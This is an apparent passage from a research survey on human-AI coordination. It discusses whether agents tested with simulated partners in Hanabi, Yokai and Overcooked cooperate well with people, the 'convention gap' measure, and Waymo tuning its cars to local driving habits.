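Good design can remove much of the conflict between adapting and being predictable if the agent has a default that people can learn, changes its behavior in response to something the person does or can see, and keeps the new behavior until there is a reason to change again. This last condition prevents the agent from switching back and forth endlessly. Agents that learn to lead or follow need similar restraint, because trying out a better convention makes them harder to predict until the partner has responded.

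The evidence for this comes mostly from short encounters. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* covers 50 works, of which only 7 involved people and AI adapting to each other and only 11 went beyond a single episode. Over months, people may learn a rule well enough to exploit it, as those who refused to give way in the hallway did, or they may forget which instruction caused a change.

Some conflict between adaptability and predictability remains under any design. When an agent first meets someone, it may not know enough about that person to apply its rule for adapting. A developer who corrects a system's mistakes also has to choose between making it more accurate and keeping it consistent with what users have learned about it, although warning users about what has changed might help them adjust.

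Being both adaptable and predictable is hardest for an agent that deals with several people at once. Weber and Camerer's managers had this problem after the merger, when no short name suited both employees. Similarly, an assistant writing to a team split between London and New York can't adapt the order of its dates to each reader. Although it can write "3 April", which is slightly longer but clear to both, many conventions have no such substitute.

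## Whether scores with simulated partners predict success with people

Developers can seldom try every design on the people who will use it, so they usually test agents with other programs first. Researchers use four kinds of test partner:

| Test partner | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies from separate training runs | The method leads to compatible behaviour each time | Whether anyone else behaves that way |
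| Agents built by other methods | The agent can work with some partners unlike itself | Whether people resemble those partners |
| Human proxies | The agent suits the common habits of the people whose games the developers recorded | Whether it suits their rarer habits, or other people |
| People | The agent worked with these people, at this task, for this long | Whether it would work with other people, or for longer |

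### What each kind of partner can show

In strict zero-shot coordination, two teams would build agents separately from the same description of a method. Researchers usually run one team's program several times from different random starting points instead. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this shortcut hides failures. They made 22 versions of the Other-Play training method for a cooperative card game called Yokai, varying details such as the type of network, and trained each version eight times. Half the versions played too badly to keep. In the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points with one another, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The shortcut therefore seems safe for this method and game, but the scores may not predict success with people, because all the agents were trained with the same method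 and people don't use it.

Agents built by other methods are a harder test, but the result depends on which ones the researchers choose. In the Hanabi results of Hu and colleagues, Other-Play scored 22.81 with a partner that signals with ranks and 4.05 with one that signals with colours. Off-belief learning at level 4 scored 14.46 and 21.78. If a share r of the test partners signal with ranks and the rest with colours, Other-Play has the higher average when

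22.81r + 4.05(1 − r) > 14.46r + 21.78(1 − r),

which means when r is above 68%. The researchers' choice of partners can decide which method wins, and only knowledge of the eventual users could justify that choice.

A human proxy is a simulated partner that stands in for people to make testing cheaper. Researchers often use one to compare designs and then test the best ones with a few people. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), for example, describes tests with a proxy followed by a trial with 20 people. If the proxy leads researchers to reject a good design, the later trial can't reveal the mistake, because it doesn't include that design.

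Trials with people also have limits. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an adaptive Overcooked agent scored higher with people than two other agents did. Each of the 119 participants spent only four minutes with each agent, too short to show whether people would come to rely on an agent's habits or tire of them.

### A near-perfect score that did not carry over

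The clearest evidence that tests with copies can mislead comes from a Hanabi learner that Chirra and colleagues rewarded strongly for keeping its choices random during training. It scored 24.43 out of 25 with separately trained copies of itself, but 11.64 with bots trained on human games and 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

Strong randomness in training can lead a learner to treat interchangeable colours alike, so that separate runs no longer split over arbitrary colour codes. The runs then agree with one another, but on habits that no human player helped to choose. The table compares this learner with others that had no guide:

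| Agent | Separately made copies | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with strong randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |

Adding randomness raised the score with copies by nearly nine points but did not clearly raise the score with either kind of bot. A developer who looked only at scores with copies would choose the learner with strong randomness and rank Fable's programs fourth out of five. With the human-trained bots, that learner comes last and Fable's programs come a close second.

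The two kinds of bot also give conflicting results, although both represent players who use the H-Group conventions. Off-belief learning at level 4 does well with the human-trained bots and terribly with the Will-Hanabi bot. The human-trained bots are networks that take the whole game into account, so they may adjust when a partner's moves don't fit the conventions. The Will-Hanabi bot follows written rules, and a few misread hints can make the team lose all its lives and therefore all its points. Scores with people would probably fall somewhere between the two, but we can't tell where from these results.

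Comparing teams of programs with teams of people doesn't show how well a program would play with a person. In one version of Yokai, programs written by Fable and GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.9 and 6.5 points with separately written programs, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games. No person played with a program. A mixed team could do worse than either kind of team, as happened when people played the tangram game with GPT-5.

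### Building a stand-in for Hanabi players

The human-trained bots come from a public test that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues introduced in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose players use the H-Group conventions. They first trained networks to predict each player's next move from what that player had seen so far.

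These imitators lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games with copies of themselves, and in 66% to 76% of three-player games. An imitator that makes one unusual move can end up in a situation missing from the records, where its next move is likely to be worse. The researchers therefore trained the networks further by self-play while keeping their play close to the imitator's, as with Diplodocus. This produced four proxies, two for each team size, which lost all their lives in less than 0.4% of games with copies of themselves.

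Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the proxies still played like people by testing them on human games left out of training. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of moves exactly, slightly fewer than the imitators did. Because several moves are often reasonable, it also matters that the person's move was one of the proxy's two highest-ranked moves in 82% of cases. When a hint token was available, the two-player proxies gave hints about as often as people did, on 45% and 48% of turns compared with 47% for people.

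The proxies also play well with the original imitators, except when a game goes completely wrong. All of this suggests that the proxies reproduce the recorded style on average. It doesn't show that agents that do well with the proxies will do well with people, and the researchers say direct play with people is still the ultimate check.

To stop developers from fitting their agents to the proxies, the researchers keep them on a server. A developer registers a test in advance and gets 1,000 games. They also released 3,079 human games for training, few enough to reward methods that learn from limited data. The first two-player results were:

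| Agent | Average score | Median score | Error in predicting people's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Trained with an imitator as partner | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Imitator improved by self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – |
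| DeepSeek-R1 without them | 5.43 | 0 | – |
| Imitator alone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The best agent used no human games at all. The agent trained with an imitator did reach 22.59 when the imitator had learned from the full set of records, close to the proxies' own 22.76, so the small public set was probably what held it back. (DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose each move itself, played only 100 games and is far behind current models.)

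The imitator predicted people's moves best but was the worst partner. It had learned what people usually do in familiar situations, but not how to recover in unfamiliar ones. The agent trained with an imitator predicted people's moves badly but scored well. A test of how closely an agent resembles people therefore can't replace a test of how well it cooperates.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking with simulated partners carries over to people. In Siu and colleagues' larger trial, people gave agents trained by off-belief learning some of the highest ratings. But Fictitious Co-Play, which did well with people in Overcooked, came well behind with the simulated partners here, so success with people in one game is a poor guide to success with simulated partners in another.

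### What literal information leaves unexplained

A single score can't show which conventions an agent and its partner share. The convention gap is more specific, because it measures how much less often plays fail than you would expect from the literal hints and visible cards.

Fukushima and Puphal give an example of five plays whose predicted chances of failure are 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, which average 40%. If only one of the five fails, the actual failure rate is 20%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

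*The Convention Gap* proves that, with a fairly shuffled deck and a player who uses only information from the game, the gap tends to zero over many games if the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information. The gap need not come from a convention, because a partner who tends to point out playable cards also produces one.

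The gap for people is 26.2 points, which is 4.5 points larger than the gap for off-belief agents at level 5. Plays that follow a hint about another card are rare, but they explain roughly half of this difference. Multiplying the frequency of these plays by their gap in each group gives about 2.2 points of the human gap and less than 0.1 points of the agents' gap.

The clearest case was when people played a card that no hint had touched, right after a colour hint about another card. Based on the hints' literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did, a pattern that matches the finesse convention.

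Players on this site seem to arrive knowing the system. Pairs who met only once in the records, and whose members appeared in at most one other game, still had a gap of 22.1 points. These figures come from a community that teaches its conventions, and a proxy built from its games represents those players. Someone who recently learned Hanabi from the rulebook might be confused by a partner that expects a finesse.

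### What imitation loses

Fukushima and Puphal also tested whether an imitator keeps the conventions of the people it copies. They trained one network on 1,700 human games from the public set and another on a similar number of games between level 5 agents. The human imitator scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so they paired each imitator with a level 5 agent and measured only the imitator's plays. The convention gaps, in percentage points, were:

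| Situation | People | Imitator of people |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card, just after a colour hint about it | 51 to 52 | 60 |
| Just after a colour hint about another card | 61 | −6 |
| Just after a rank hint about another card | 41 | −8 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | 49 | −32 |
| Older card, with no hint about it | 43 | −18 |

The imitator of people kept the common convention but lost the rarer ones. When it played its newest card without a hint, the play failed 95.5% of the time, far more often than expected from literal information alone. It had learned that people sometimes make this play, but not when they make it. The imitator of level 5 agents kept most of their conventions, and kept more when it learned from more games.

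The partner may explain some of the loss. Level 5 agents hardly ever use a hint about one card to mean another, so even a perfect copy of a person would make mistakes if it read the agents' hints as finesses. The imitator of level 5 agents had a partner that shared its conventions, so comparing the two imitators doesn't rule out this explanation. A fairer test would pair the human imitator with people who share its conventions.

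The challenge's two-player proxies were trained on about 60 times as many games and then trained further. Fukushima and Puphal did not test them, and they may have kept the finesse. But the published checks could easily miss its loss. One check measures, from 0 to 1, how much players know about the cards they play. The average is 0.44 for people and 0.43 and 0.44 for the two-player proxies. At most 2.6% of plays follow a colour hint about another card. If a proxy switched in all of these plays from a card it knew nothing about to one whose colour it knew, its average on this measure would rise by only about 0.01.

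### The same people with different agents

Games with people can also show how an agent affects its partner's play. *The Convention Gap* analyses 2,040 games in which 228 people played with one of three older agents. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints by reasoning about what they want the person to do. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without this reasoning.

The cards people played looked about equally risky with all three agents, with predicted failure rates of 38% to 41%. But 34.4% of plays with Outer failed, compared with 14.4% with the better of the other two agents. Two people made more than half of the plays, so the overall averages depend heavily on them, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents.

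Simulated games between simple rule-based agents would not have revealed this. The gap in those games was −0.6 points, because the agents mostly played cards that were certain to fit. They rarely needed to infer anything beyond a hint's literal meaning, so their games give little indication of how well the same hints would guide a person who makes such inferences.

### Automated cars and local driving habits

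Automated cars meet people with established conventions every day, outside experiments. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) reported for the Wall Street Journal that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get past a delivery truck blocking the lane, as human drivers do.

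Waymo also says it wants its cars to be assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. This fits the argument for shared conventions, since other drivers can predict a car more easily if it does what they would do. But people on the same street want different things. One regular passenger told Bindley that the cars had become agile enough to take downtown, while a pedestrian was startled when one accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it.

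Some local driving habits are also illegal. Many Californians roll through stop signs, and one resident had heard of a Waymo car doing so, but the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. A developer has to decide which habits to adopt, and can't do that just from records of how people drive.

Waymo (2026) says that local professionals drove its vehicles for tens of thousands of miles in London, and that it used this driving to train its software in a simulated version of the city. The company's chief product officer told Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, that flashing and solid lights on emergency vehicles mean different things in different cities. A car that had learned only one city's signals could misread another's. Waymo's cars operated in 15 US cities by August 2026, but The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that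 even there they still kept meeting situations for which they had no prepared response.

This is weak evidence about narrow tuning because it consists mostly of company statements and anecdotes, and nobody compared otherwise identical cars with and without the change. The earlier cars may have been too cautious for any busy city, in which case San Francisco's conventions had little to do with their trouble there. The Overcooked experiments showed that unexpected situations are not necessarily clashes of convention.

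Waymo's safety figures are not enough to answer the question. In December 2025, the company reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, and in April 2026 it reported 92% fewer. Both figures combine several cities and include driving from before the change. A car that always gave way might also have very few crashes while confusing or delaying other road users. A better test would be to run the same software in two cities with different driving habits and count how often other road users hesitate or brake because they misjudged the car, before and after the software had trained on local driving.
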